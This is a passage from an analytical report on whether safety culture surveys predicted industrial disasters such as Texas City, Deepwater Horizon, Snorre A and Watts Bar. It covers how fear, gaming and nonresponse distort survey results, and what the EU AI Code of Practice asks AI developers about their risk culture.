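None of the 11 nuclear measures covered major accidents. The closest was unplanned shutdowns, which are usually responses to unexpected conditions and often mean that the plant's protection worked. At the chemical company, the worst incidents were so rare over four years that Bergman and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

The climate score had almost no relation to the number of near misses at the chemical sites over the next two years, though near misses might seem a good substitute for incidents that cause real damage, since only luck separates the two. Bergman and colleagues found this disconcerting. Staff had some freedom over whether to report a near miss and what to call it, so a site with a good climate could have had fewer near misses but reported a larger share of them, leaving the count about the same.

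The company also recorded "learning events", such as a leaking pipe or a job done without a permit, which staff could report if they thought others might learn from them. Sites that reported more of these events in the year before the survey had lower climate scores, although the most safety-minded sites might have been expected to report the most. This is another reason not to take a high number of voluntary reports as proof of a healthy culture.

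Small samples and the choice of outcome have limited offshore research. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2003 study of 13 oil and gas installations in which sites with better climate scores tended to have fewer accidents, but the relation was not statistically significant. With 13 installations, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.55 to pass the usual significance test, so the study would probably have missed a relation as strong as any in the nuclear data. A 1994 study of about 860 Norwegian offshore workers, which Christian and colleagues included, had a much larger sample, but it compared workers' views with accidents they reported themselves, which were not necessarily the kind that could destroy a platform.

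Leaks of oil and gas would be a better test. They are far more common than explosions, and a spark can turn a large leak into one. Unlike a fall on the stairs, a leak may also have a great deal to do with how well managers maintain valves. To test a survey at AI developers, researchers would first have to agree on an equivalent event that is common enough to count, serious enough to matter, and hard for a company to leave out of its records.

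## What did the instruments show before known accidents?

Major accidents are too rare to correlate usefully with safety culture assessments, but a few organisations assessed their culture shortly before an accident, so the results can be compared with what investigators later found. In some cases the assessors found serious problems that managers did not fix in time. In others the assessors reported a healthy culture, or the assessment did not cover the part of the organisation that failed.

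### Texas City: two months' warning

In September 2004 an accident killed two workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City. The refinery's manager, Don Parus, then asked for the "brutal facts" about staff attitudes, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. The Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. It delivered its report on 21 January 2005.

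The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes the results at length. The consultants wrote that the refinery rewarded production and budget compliance "before anything else". They blamed most accidents on production pressure, time pressure and understaffing. Staff told many stories of reporting dangerous equipment that managers kept running because "the unit cannot come down now". The consultants had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people who worked closest to the valves. Those workers thought managers should worry less about seat belts and more about explosions.

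The consultants also explained why a manager might behave this way. Managers were judged on the current year's injuries and budget, but the consequences of neglecting equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch", and the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997.

Parus accepted the findings. He was already contesting a 25% budget cut that BP's refining executives had ordered for 2005, and he won back less than half of it. In February his team presented the survey results to two of those executives and asked them to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget. The executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but held back because injury rates had improved. On 15 March the refinery warned in its own safety plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later Parus summarised the survey for his supervisors and told them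 safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

On 23 March, a distillation tower overfilled during a start-up and released flammable liquid. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 (Pitcher, 2007).

The survey's warning was clear, and it had reached the people who could have acted on it. Two months was too short to repair an ageing refinery but long enough to postpone a start-up. To know which start-up to postpone, though, Parus would have needed the refinery's equipment records, not a survey of attitudes. The records showed that in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the level instrument could measure. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look it up in the computerised history. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same unit's system for venting surplus liquid and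 vapour. Three were never entered in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

Other figures had worsened while injury rates improved. Leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety actions that the refinery closed on target fell from 95% to 79%. The responsible manager traced this fall to 2003, when the measure was dropped from the bonus formula. BP's executives had these numbers or could have asked for them, but they judged the site by its injury rate.

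### Deepwater Horizon: a warning lost in the summary

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased in the Gulf of Mexico. After a series of serious accidents and near misses across the company, Transocean hired the risk-management firm Lloyd's Register to examine the safety culture of four rigs and its Houston office, according to Energy Voice. Two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon between 12 and 16 March 2010. They interviewed at least 40 workers, in focus groups and one to one, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times coverage. The rig exploded on 20 April and killed 11 people.

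Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* reports that Lloyd's Register called safety management on the rig "relatively strong", although fewer than half of the workers felt that they could report, without reprisal, an action that had led to a risky situation, such as damaging equipment or dropping something from a height. The reviewers noticed that this seemed to contradict their view of trust on the rig, and suggested that much of the fear of reprisal probably concerned dropped objects. One worker did write of being "petrified" of dropping anything, for fear of being fired. But workers who fear being fired for dropping a tool are unlikely to be more open about a larger mistake.

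Workers also said that they could take concerns to their supervisors on the rig, but only about matters the rig could settle itself. They felt they had little influence higher up. This mattered because a separate assessment of the rig's equipment had found problems that a supervisor probably could not fix alone. Key parts of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years (Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010)). CBS News' *Gulf Rig Workers Had Big Safety Concerns* adds that the assessors rated 26 components or systems "bad" or "poor". Anyone could have checked whether the inspection was overdue without asking for opinions, though the delay does not prove that those parts caused the disaster.

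The New York Times also reported that many workers had entered made-up data in the rig's safety observation system, in which crew members report hazards on cards. These entries would have made the crew seem vigilant to managers who counted the cards.

After the explosion, a Transocean spokesman complained that the press had taken the criticisms out of context and contradicted the inspectors' overall conclusion. He was right about the conclusion, and an executive who read only that line in March would have felt reassured. Reading the answer about reprisals might have led an executive to send someone back to the rig, although there were only five weeks between the visit and the explosion.

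The Macondo explosion was BP's second disaster in five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that the company's policies still focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators. BP had developed a stronger risk management system after Texas City, but the well did not benefit from it.

### Snorre A: a healthy score

Snorre A is an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. On 28 November 2004, as a crew pulled tubing out of a damaged well, gas escaped and came up through the sea beneath the platform. According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, the gas approached a concentration at which one spark could have engulfed the whole platform. Helicopters took away most of the 216 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the 35 who stayed stopped the blowout the next morning by mixing heavy mud and pumping it into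 the well.

Staff on the platform answered a safety culture survey in 2003, about a year before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout. *Human Factors* (2020), an information paper from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, summarises the comparison.

| Topic | Survey, 2003 | Investigation after the blowout |
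|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Rigorous | Not done, and poorly understood |
| Rules | People complied with them | Breaking them was normal |
| Communication about safety | Strong | Poor |
| Priorities | Safety | Production targets |
| Incidents | Staff reported them, and they led to changes | Many went unreported, and the company made little use of them |

The survey therefore failed on the points that later proved important. One explanation is normalisation, as Vaughan described it at NASA. Another is that the survey was answered by platform staff, who could hardly have rated planning they took no part in. Norway's safety regulator found 28 breaches of the regulations, and 21 of them occurred onshore while engineers were planning the work.

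The organisation may also have changed. The oil company Statoil took over the platform in 2003, becoming its third operator in about three years, so staff may have answered the survey early in a new regime. However, the platform's chief safety delegate said after the blowout that its owners, including the two previous companies, had driven it very hard for years, "like a supercharged car". If he was right, the weaknesses already existed when staff filled in the questionnaire. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) also attributed the blowout to the company's organisation, management and systems.

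NOPSEMA concludes from such evidence that surveys do not reliably predict major accidents and may be a poor use of a limited safety budget. Snorre A shows that a good score cannot rule out a disaster, but a single case cannot show how often good scores are misleading. NOPSEMA also names Texas City as a site where low injury rates preceded a catastrophe, but the survey there was a much better indicator of the risk than the injury rate.

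### A squadron that scored well for breaking rules

Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, repeated Antonsen's comparison with a more detailed kind of survey. They had surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in September 2013. That October, one of its crews struck a light post with the rotor blades while taxiing to a parking place after a training mission.

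The survey described five levels of maturity for each of 28 topics. Staff read the descriptions in random order and picked the one closest to life in their squadron. Thirty-one of the 76 members replied. On rule-breaking, 63% picked the most mature description, in which the squadron trusts crews to recognise when a regulation does not fit the situation. On employees' authority to make their own safety judgements, 87% picked the most mature description.

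The investigators found that the crew had used non-standard radio calls and turned left without clearance from the loadmaster, who was keeping a lookout. The co-pilot had noticed the post but did not mention it because it seemed far enough away. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the survey had predicted the opposite of what happened, since qualities it rated as mature were among the causes.

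The title's "in reverse" claims too much for one accident involving one crew, especially as the researchers themselves decided which level of the ladder matched each of the investigators' findings. The two accounts also agree more than the title suggests. Staff described a squadron that lets crews use their own judgement about rules, and the investigators described a crew doing so. But the ladder's designers had placed this freedom at the top level, while the investigators treated it as a cause of the accident. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues partly recognise the problem, noting that the least and the most mature descriptions of rule-breaking both leave crews a great deal of freedom. If designers decide in advance that a habit is a strength, organisations where it is common will score high on it, even where it is dangerous.

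### Davis-Besse: the regulator was looking elsewhere

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking cooling water had eaten away nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's head, leaving about a quarter of an inch of metal. Lochbaum writes that if the remaining metal had burst, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the head because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

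The NRC had thought Davis-Besse was the safest plant in its region, and perhaps in the country, so it had moved some of its oversight to other plants. The reduced oversight made it harder to discover that the NRC was wrong about the plant. INPO had not yet written its safety culture principles.

Even a survey could easily have missed the problem at Davis-Besse if it covered only whether workers felt free to speak up. The NRC later contrasted the plant with Millstone, where workers had kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Workers at Davis-Besse did speak up, but managers left the problems uncorrected for long periods. In 2003, only 7% of Davis-Besse workers said that they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The share may have been higher before, because by then the plant had been shut down for a year and the NRC was watching closely. A survey about what had happened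 to the last problem each worker reported would have had a better chance of detecting the problem.

### Boeing: a form that nobody filled in

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA surveyed its own safety staff after the crashes, later in 2019, and some of their comments concerned Boeing. According to the National Academies, one employee compared meetings with the company to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". This was evidence about the regulator's weakness as much as about Boeing's culture.

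Congress also required the FAA to convene a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and the certification work that Boeing's engineers do on the FAA's behalf. The panel reviewed seven surveys and thousands of pages of company documents, and drew on more than 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Some employees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

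The next failure came on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The expert panel had gathered most of its evidence before that day but published it seven weeks after, so outsiders got no warning from it.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its process for removing parts, and found that the FAA's oversight had also been ineffective.

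The experts had found real weaknesses, but their review was not designed to find a missing record on a factory floor. An auditor could have found such gaps by picking repairs that required opening or removing a part and checking whether the paperwork recorded that step. Frequent gaps would also have been good evidence about the culture.

After the accident, Boeing urged employees to use Speak Up, its internal reporting channel, and announced a sharp rise in submissions in early 2024. As with airlines' voluntary reports, the rise could be good or bad news. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA duties to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.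 The experts had worried about this kind of interference, and the alleged violations date from the months when they were finishing their review.

### The cases nobody writes up

All of these cases involve an accident or a near disaster. Judging whether a poor assessment is a useful warning also requires assessments from organisations where neither occurred.

| | Serious accident followed | No serious accident followed |
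|---|---|---|
| **Poor assessment** | Texas City; parts of the Deepwater Horizon review | Salem and Hope Creek, Susquehanna and a few others, known mainly because a regulator stepped in |
| **Good assessment** | Snorre A; the overall verdict on Deepwater Horizon | Probably the largest group, and almost undocumented |

A made-up example shows why the right-hand column is needed. Suppose that surveyors assess 1,000 plants, that ten of these later have a major accident, and that eight of the ten had poor scores. If 198 of the other 990 plants also had poor scores, the survey is valuable, because about 4% of low-scoring plants had an accident, compared with 0.25% of the rest. But if 792 of the 990 had poor scores, the accident rate was 1% in both groups, so the scores did not help predict accidents. Someone who read only the ten accident reports could not distinguish between these two cases.

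Even with the valuable version of this survey, an accident would follow only eight of the 206 warnings. A manager who ignored poor scores would rarely see an accident follow, and might reasonably come to think of the scores as noise.

The few documented cases of poor survey results without a disaster are hard to interpret, because the surveys may have been false alarms or intervention by the NRC may have prevented an accident. Lochbaum reports that 15 to 20% of workers surveyed in 2003 and 2004 at the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants in New Jersey did not see the employee concerns programme as a workable way to report problems. Three outside teams found that the owner was slow to fix safety equipment and often fixed it badly. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, a survey in late 2006 pointed to problems in the maintenance and radiation protection departments.

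Hindsight also distorts the evidence from sites that had accidents. Investigators who know that a refinery exploded look for faults that explain the explosion, and they read old memos in that light. Pitcher reported that BP "strongly disagreed" with the Chemical Safety Board's findings about its culture. Antonsen trusted the investigators of Snorre A over the survey, on the grounds that an organisation looks harder after an accident. The investigators probably did look harder, but only at a platform that had just had a blowout. Nobody sent the same team to a neighbouring platform with a clean record, where it might have found a dozen breaches.

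This objection is weakest for Texas City, because some of the evidence there was comparative and predated the explosion. The consultants called the refinery's level of worry unique among their clients. Senior contractors told them that many of its hazards did not exist at other plants in the area. In 2004 the refinery ranked last of 29 on the Gulf Coast, and 79th of 82 in the country, for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. Those rankings include dozens of refineries that did not explode, so they provide a little of the missing comparison.

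Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest testing any predictive instrument in places where work went safely as well as where it failed. Lloyd's Register's review for Transocean came close to such a test because it covered four rigs in the same programme, and only one, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded that spring. Across the four rigs combined, nearly 40% of the workers interviewed said that the company usually investigated problems in order to assign blame. Separate results for each rig would show whether the Deepwater Horizon stood out from the other three before the explosion.

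## How do fear, gaming and survey fatigue distort the readings?

Staff on Snorre A may have believed every favourable answer they gave. Elsewhere, scores come out high even though people suspect that something is wrong, because they answer more favourably than they believe, say nothing, or work for managers who rewrite the results. The made-up hazard cards on the Deepwater Horizon were a crude example. A better-documented one is the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee, whose owner had years of worrying survey results before the NRC intervened.

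### People describe themselves generously

In the nuclear survey that Morrow and colleagues analysed, almost everyone agreed with the "personal responsibility" statements, which predicted little. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, probably explains the high agreement.

Interviews at Watts Bar show that such answers about duty can miss a fear of retaliation. The plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. In early 2016, two outside consultants interviewed 45 randomly chosen members of the shift crews that run the reactor. According to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017), all 45 accepted personal responsibility for identifying safety and quality concerns and said they would raise them with their supervisors. Yet a third were not confident that they could raise such a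 concern without retaliation, and 49% lacked that confidence about concerns of any kind.

NRC inspectors noticed a related problem that September, when they spoke to 136 Watts Bar employees. Nearly all were willing to raise a nuclear safety concern, but many would not raise other kinds. When asked for examples, they mentioned deficient procedures and work orders closed before the work was finished, both of which can affect nuclear safety. An employee could therefore truthfully say they would report nuclear safety concerns and still keep quiet about a badly maintained pump.

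Asking people about their colleagues avoids self-flattery, but a whole control room may know about the same notorious case. Among the shift staff, 38% said they had personally met a negative reaction after raising a concern, and 66% knew someone who had. The 66% therefore shows how far such stories had spread, not how many people managers had mistreated. That spread is still worth measuring, because people who have never had any trouble themselves can be afraid to speak up after hearing about someone who did.

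### Fear at Watts Bar

On 11 November 2015, staff at the centre that coordinates work during shutdowns wanted the Watts Bar control room to keep heating the reactor without its normal letdown, the flow that drains off excess cooling water. The NRC later fined TVA $900,000 over violations connected with that day, according to ExchangeMonitor's *TVA Watts Bar Plant Slapped With Near $1M Fine*. In December, someone at the plant complained to the NRC about the environment for raising concerns. The following month, managers took a senior operator who had recently raised a safety concern off shift duty. They cited an earlier performance problem, but colleagues and the outside consultants saw the move as retaliation.

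In March 2016, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told TVA in a letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), that it had concluded operators feared retaliation. The NRC also concluded that managers had received information about the problem without fully acknowledging it or acting on it. It had not found any serious safety violations at that point.

The crews gave some unfavourable answers despite their fear. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in their unit supervisor at 4.9, in the plant manager at 2.6 and in the site vice president at 1.9. A single question about trust in "management" would have hidden these differences. Some 79% said they felt comfortable questioning a decision by site managers or the outage centre, but their comments showed that they would do as they were told if anyone pushed back. Several said that operators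 used to resist at "level 10" and now resisted at level 1.

Other workers refused to answer. When staff from TVA's employee concerns programme, its internal channel for safety complaints, tried for the third time to interview instrument technicians, one told them to leave. Another turned his badge around so that nobody could identify him as having refused. An analyst would normally record these refusals as missing data, although they were among the clearest signs of fear at the plant.

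### What the owner's own monitoring reported

TVA had strong evidence of trouble two years earlier. A specialist firm, Synergy, had surveyed TVA's nuclear plants in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and Watts Bar's scores for safety culture and for freedom to raise concerns fell over that period. The 2013 results put the plant in the bottom tenth of the industry. Staff also wrote 1,203 comments, 82% of them negative. So the survey detected the trouble despite whatever fear existed at the time.

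TVA responded with a detailed improvement plan, but aimed it at first-line supervisors and the people below them. Consultants hired by the inspector general to review the case thought the main problem was senior managers' behaviour. In 2015 TVA used a different survey firm, which had no recognised experience with nuclear safety culture and no earlier results from TVA to compare with. TVA cited the new survey as evidence that it was above industry norms, though the survey gave no industry norm for the traits it scored. The consultants could not find out why TVA had changed firms. The reason may have been innocent, but the change interrupted a series of scores that had been falling. Even the new survey showed Watts Bar doing worse than TVA's other two nuclear plants.

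TVA also had a panel to watch for early signs of a weak culture. Its minutes from August and November 2015 give no sign that it was aware of a problem. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors read the minutes from 2014 to August 2016 and found that the panel had marked leaders' safety values and actions as needing improvement only twice, both times after people outside the panel had identified the issue. It had rated them acceptable since the last quarter of 2015, when the reactor heat-up took place. The inspectors concluded in *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2017) that weak criteria for judging culture had probably contributed to the missed warnings. A rule fixed in advance, such as an outside review whenever a score falls into the industry's bottom tenth, would have made it harder for the panel to reassure itself.

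The results of the shift interviews also changed as they were passed up the organisation. Staff of the employee concerns programme repeatedly edited the outside consultants' report and wrote its executive summary themselves. They removed the phrase "chilled work environment" except where the consultants were quoting an informant, and introduced "degraded work environment", which has no regulatory definition or consequences. Members of the team that later analysed the causes gave the inspector general's staff eight different definitions of the new term. That team's analysis also left out the shift interviews and discussed only a second round of interviews, mostly with managers, which had given a milder picture.

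TVA's chief executive, Bill Johnson, told the Associated Press (2017) that the company had never contested the NRC's finding and that the inspector general's report did not describe the plant's current state. He said he could not answer whether TVA had dictated the content of outside reports. The inspector general did not interview a representative sample, so the anecdotes do not show how common each practice was. But the NRC and three outside assessments that TVA commissioned in 2016 also found serious problems with the work environment.

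### When someone's rating depends on the score

People have more reason to manipulate a survey when it affects their pay or career. One Watts Bar manager recalled that, after a set of survey results came in, a senior leader wanted a subordinate disciplined for letting his staff answer as they had. The leader also told the manager to lower a department head's leadership rating for failing to manage the responses. If this single account is accurate, the quickest way for a supervisor to earn a better rating the next year was to pressure staff before they took the survey.

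Well-meant incentives carry the same risk. When the NRC ordered the South Texas Project to use employees' views in appraising their supervisors, it gave supervisors a reason to treat people fairly, but also to ask for good reviews. Managers paid for completed work can instead mark a job complete before it is finished.

Rewards for low injury counts can also make a survey look less useful than it is. Suppose one site with a good safety climate has 10 injuries and records 8, while another with a poor climate has 20 and also records 8, because a reported injury costs the whole team its bonus. An analyst would find no relation between climate and recorded injuries, even though the second site had twice as many injuries. If sites with poor climates generally hide more injuries, the true link between climate and later injuries is stronger than Beus and colleagues estimated.

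If hidden injuries were weakening the correlation, it should be stronger for serious injuries, since a broken leg is harder to hide than a cut finger. In the pooled studies, the correlation was weaker for serious injuries, but there were too few groups to settle the matter.

### Who answers, and who has stopped

Survey fatigue sets in when people tire of questionnaires or decide that answering them changes nothing. The response rate for the FAA's internal survey has risen even though Congress made the survey annual. About a quarter of the aviation safety staff replied in 2019, 30% in 2022 and 37% in 2023. FAA officials told the National Academies that surveys of federal employees normally get about 40%. The NRC gets 70% or more in its safety culture surveys.

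The FAA changed several things before the 2023 survey, so nobody can say which helped. Some staff had found the 2022 questionnaire long and hard to relate to their work. In 2023 each person received 20 questions chosen at random from more than 80, and people took less than eight minutes on average. Senior managers promoted the survey, and a neutral third party ran it to keep the answers anonymous. The FAA had also replaced a general questionnaire about organisational culture with one about safety, so it cannot treat a difference between the two years' scores as a change in culture.

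People have good reason to stop replying when earlier surveys led to no action. Most of the Watts Bar employees who spoke to the NRC in September 2016 did not believe that anyone promptly reviewed their concerns or properly resolved them. They had also seen conditions get worse over the course of three surveys. The National Academies warned the FAA that employees might not trust its survey if they thought managers were running it only because Congress required them to.

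A falling response rate in one department may therefore be a warning in itself, and a company should report it alongside the score. A high rate is less informative than it looks, because managers can chase people until they reply, and people who reply may still be afraid. Lochbaum reports that in 2012, 39% of the NRC's own staff did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal.

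### What silence does to an average

In the 2010 nuclear survey, 3,031 of the 6,333 people invited responded, or 48%. The average score was 5.61. Suppose that the silent 52% would have scored one point lower, at 4.61. The true average would then be:

0.48 × 5.61 + 0.52 × 4.61 ≈ 5.09

The error is the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the gap between them and those who did, here 0.52 × 1. Inviting twice as many people would not reduce it if the same proportion replied.

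An error of 0.52 is large for this survey, where the site averages had an estimated standard deviation of only about 0.22. That estimate comes from the standard deviation of individual scores, 0.79, and the ICC figures worked out earlier. If every site had the same share of non-respondents and the same gap between respondents' and non-respondents' scores, all the averages would be too high by the same amount and the ranking would not change. But if 70% replied at one site and 30% at another, a one-point gap would inflate the first average by 0.3 and the second by 0.7. The second site would then appear 0.4 points better even if the true averages were equal.

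Nobody knows whether the staff who didn't reply were unhappier than those who did. Angry people may be the most eager to reply, and if the majority who didn't reply would have scored one point higher, the true average would be about 6.13. FAA officials checked that the 2023 respondents had roughly the same mix of front-line and management jobs as the whole workforce. That check is sensible, but people in the same job can differ in how worried they are, so it doesn't show that the respondents' views were typical.

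Nonresponse distorts results most when it changes between surveys. Suppose a company has 100 staff, of whom 70 are content and give a score of 6, and 30 are worried and give a score of 4. If everyone replies, the average is 5.4. If 20 of the worried staff stop replying the next year, the average rises to 5.75. An executive looking only at the average would see an improvement, although nobody has changed their mind.

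Researchers can estimate how nonrespondents differ from respondents by comparing people who reply at once with those who reply only after a reminder, assuming that late repliers are more like people who never reply. They can also interview a random handful of nonrespondents. Both methods require someone to know who has answered, so the survey is confidential but not strictly anonymous. The administrator of the 2010 survey faced the same trade-off, since the reminders went only to people who had not yet responded.

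### Remedies, and how to get around them

Having an outside firm run the survey should make staff more candid, but it costs money and can make managers feel less responsible for the results. The National Academies want the organisation to keep ownership of the process, partly because employees may conclude that a company isn't serious about the survey if it hands the whole job to a contractor. Watts Bar shows the danger of too much ownership. A company can get candid answers and still keep ownership if the outside firm controls the questions, the data and the wording of its report, while the company controls its response. The firm may still soften bad news to keep the contract. One of the consultants who interviewed the Watts Bar crews was not invited back to present the second round of results, and blamed this on managers' dislike of the first.

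Anonymity is hard to protect in small teams. The inspector general reported that three of the four staff who handled employee concerns did not feel safe raising problems in their own workplace, and their colleagues would have had a fair chance of guessing which three. Organizations usually address this by publishing results only for groups above a minimum size, but readers can sometimes work out a smaller group's results by subtraction. If a department of 12 averages 5.0 and a ten-person team within it averages 5.4, the other two people must average 3.0. Stricter limits prevent this but also hide the results of small teams, which may include the ones that do the most safety-critical work. A manager who expects a bad score can also hide it by merging a troubled team into a larger, happier one.

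A company can survey random samples of staff over the year so that each person gets fewer questionnaires, but the results are less precise. One-third of the 45 Watts Bar shift staff interviewed feared retaliation, so the share across all the crews could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 47%. Random selection protects against bias only if the people selected reply, and a manager who learns their names can coach them.

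Rotating the questions, as the FAA did, shortens the survey and makes coaching harder. But if 37% of about 7,000 staff each answered a quarter of the questions, each question got only about 650 answers. That is enough for the whole office, but in a unit of 20 people, about seven would reply and each question would get only one or two answers. Whoever maintains the list of questions could also quietly drop any that produce embarrassing results.

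Interviews can uncover what a rating scale misses, such as the Watts Bar employees' narrow idea of nuclear safety. But they take far more staff time, and the answers depend on who asks. The technicians who sent the employee concerns staff away might have talked to someone from outside, and most first-line supervisors at the plant preferred the inspector general to the internal programme. Managers can also influence the findings by choosing who is interviewed or which results go into the final report.

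### Records kept for other reasons

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by using unobtrusive indicators, which come from records that staff keep for other purposes. Besides missed audits, the National Academies suggest watching for missed deadlines and rising staff turnover. Watts Bar's files contained several other indicators of this kind.

| Record | Possible warning sign | How someone could game it |
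|---|---|---|
| Audit schedule | Quality auditors had not examined Watts Bar's employee concerns programme for three years, though an audit was due every two | Count an audit of a sister plant |
| Concerns raised inside and outside the company | From 2013 to mid-2016, people on site took 34 allegations to the NRC, while the internal programme opened 30 formal investigations | Open more internal investigations into trivial matters, or discourage people from going outside |
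| Successive drafts of an investigation | A plan to change senior managers' behaviour disappeared from a 2015 analysis of fire protection failures, at the site vice president's request | Agree the wording in conversation before anyone writes a draft |
| Deadlines for repairs | Managers keep extending them | Close the job before it is finished |
| Staff turnover | Experienced safety staff leave faster than other employees | Move people to other posts so that they do not count as leavers |

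These records already exist, but an outsider needs permission to see them and enough knowledge of the organisation to interpret them. Drafts and complaint files may also contain names or legal advice. TVA asked the inspector general to withhold parts of the Watts Bar report, citing attorney-client privilege, and the published version has passages blacked out.

The records also lose some value once managers know someone is counting them. An assessor can make gaming harder by choosing a few files at random each time and checking them against the work itself, such as by inspecting the pump described in a closed work order. Counts held outside the company are even harder to change. In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, more than about any other plant in the country. Sixteen of them came in the last four months of the year, after TVA had begun repairing the culture.

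## What do rules, auditors and rating groups already ask AI developers about culture?

A federal regulator and an inspector general could demand Watts Bar's files and question its staff. The outside checks on AI developers are newer and looser: a European code, a California law, two public ratings, and evaluators invited by the companies. Several mention culture, but none yet requires a developer to measure its culture and publish the result.

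### The EU's "healthy risk culture"

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, offers them one way to meet those duties. In its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The chapter gives seven example indicators of such a culture, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The right-hand column of this table adds records that an assessor could check for each indicator.

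| Indicator in the Code | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Whether staff can describe the framework |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Decision records that include an objection and the reply to it |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Bonus rules, and who appraises the safety reviewers |
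| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the results |
| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | Time to a reply, and changes made after reports |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The annual notice |
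| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks | Later pay, appraisals and departures of people who reported |

The Code mentions anonymous staff surveys only as an example, one of seven indicators of a healthy culture. The indicators are joined by "and/or", so a developer can claim a healthy culture without running a survey. The Code is stricter about who is responsible for risk. It lists four arrangements for assigning that responsibility, and a large company must adopt all those appropriate to its risks before it can presume that it has complied.

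A developer that does run a survey can choose how often to run it, who administers it and what counts as a good result. The suggested topics are also not the most revealing ones. Willingness to raise concerns was one of the less reliable scores in the American nuclear survey, and the Watts Bar crews said they were willing to raise concerns even though they feared retaliation. The Code does not suggest asking whether the schedule overrides safety or how committed managers are to safety. Managers' commitment was the topic that best predicted later injuries in the pooled studies. A developer's safety culture could weaken while its staff still feel comfortable raising concerns, know the hotline number and understand the framework.

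Other parts of the chapter would produce better evidence. The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. Management must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power, all of which an auditor could compare from year to year. When a developer updates its safety framework, it must record what changed and why. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and list each departure with the reason. An observer could compare several consecutive lists to see whether exceptions have become routine. The public may not see these lists, because under the Code, developers need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

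The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are not on the list. Many of the signatories do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming that it would cover between five and 15 companies.

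The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, not the Code. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires these companies to test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but these duties do not mention culture. A poor survey result is therefore not an offence in itself, though it might lead the AI Office to look harder at whether the company was carrying out those duties. The NRC is in much the same position, since it enforces its regulations but not its nine traits of safety culture.

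### A reporting channel in California

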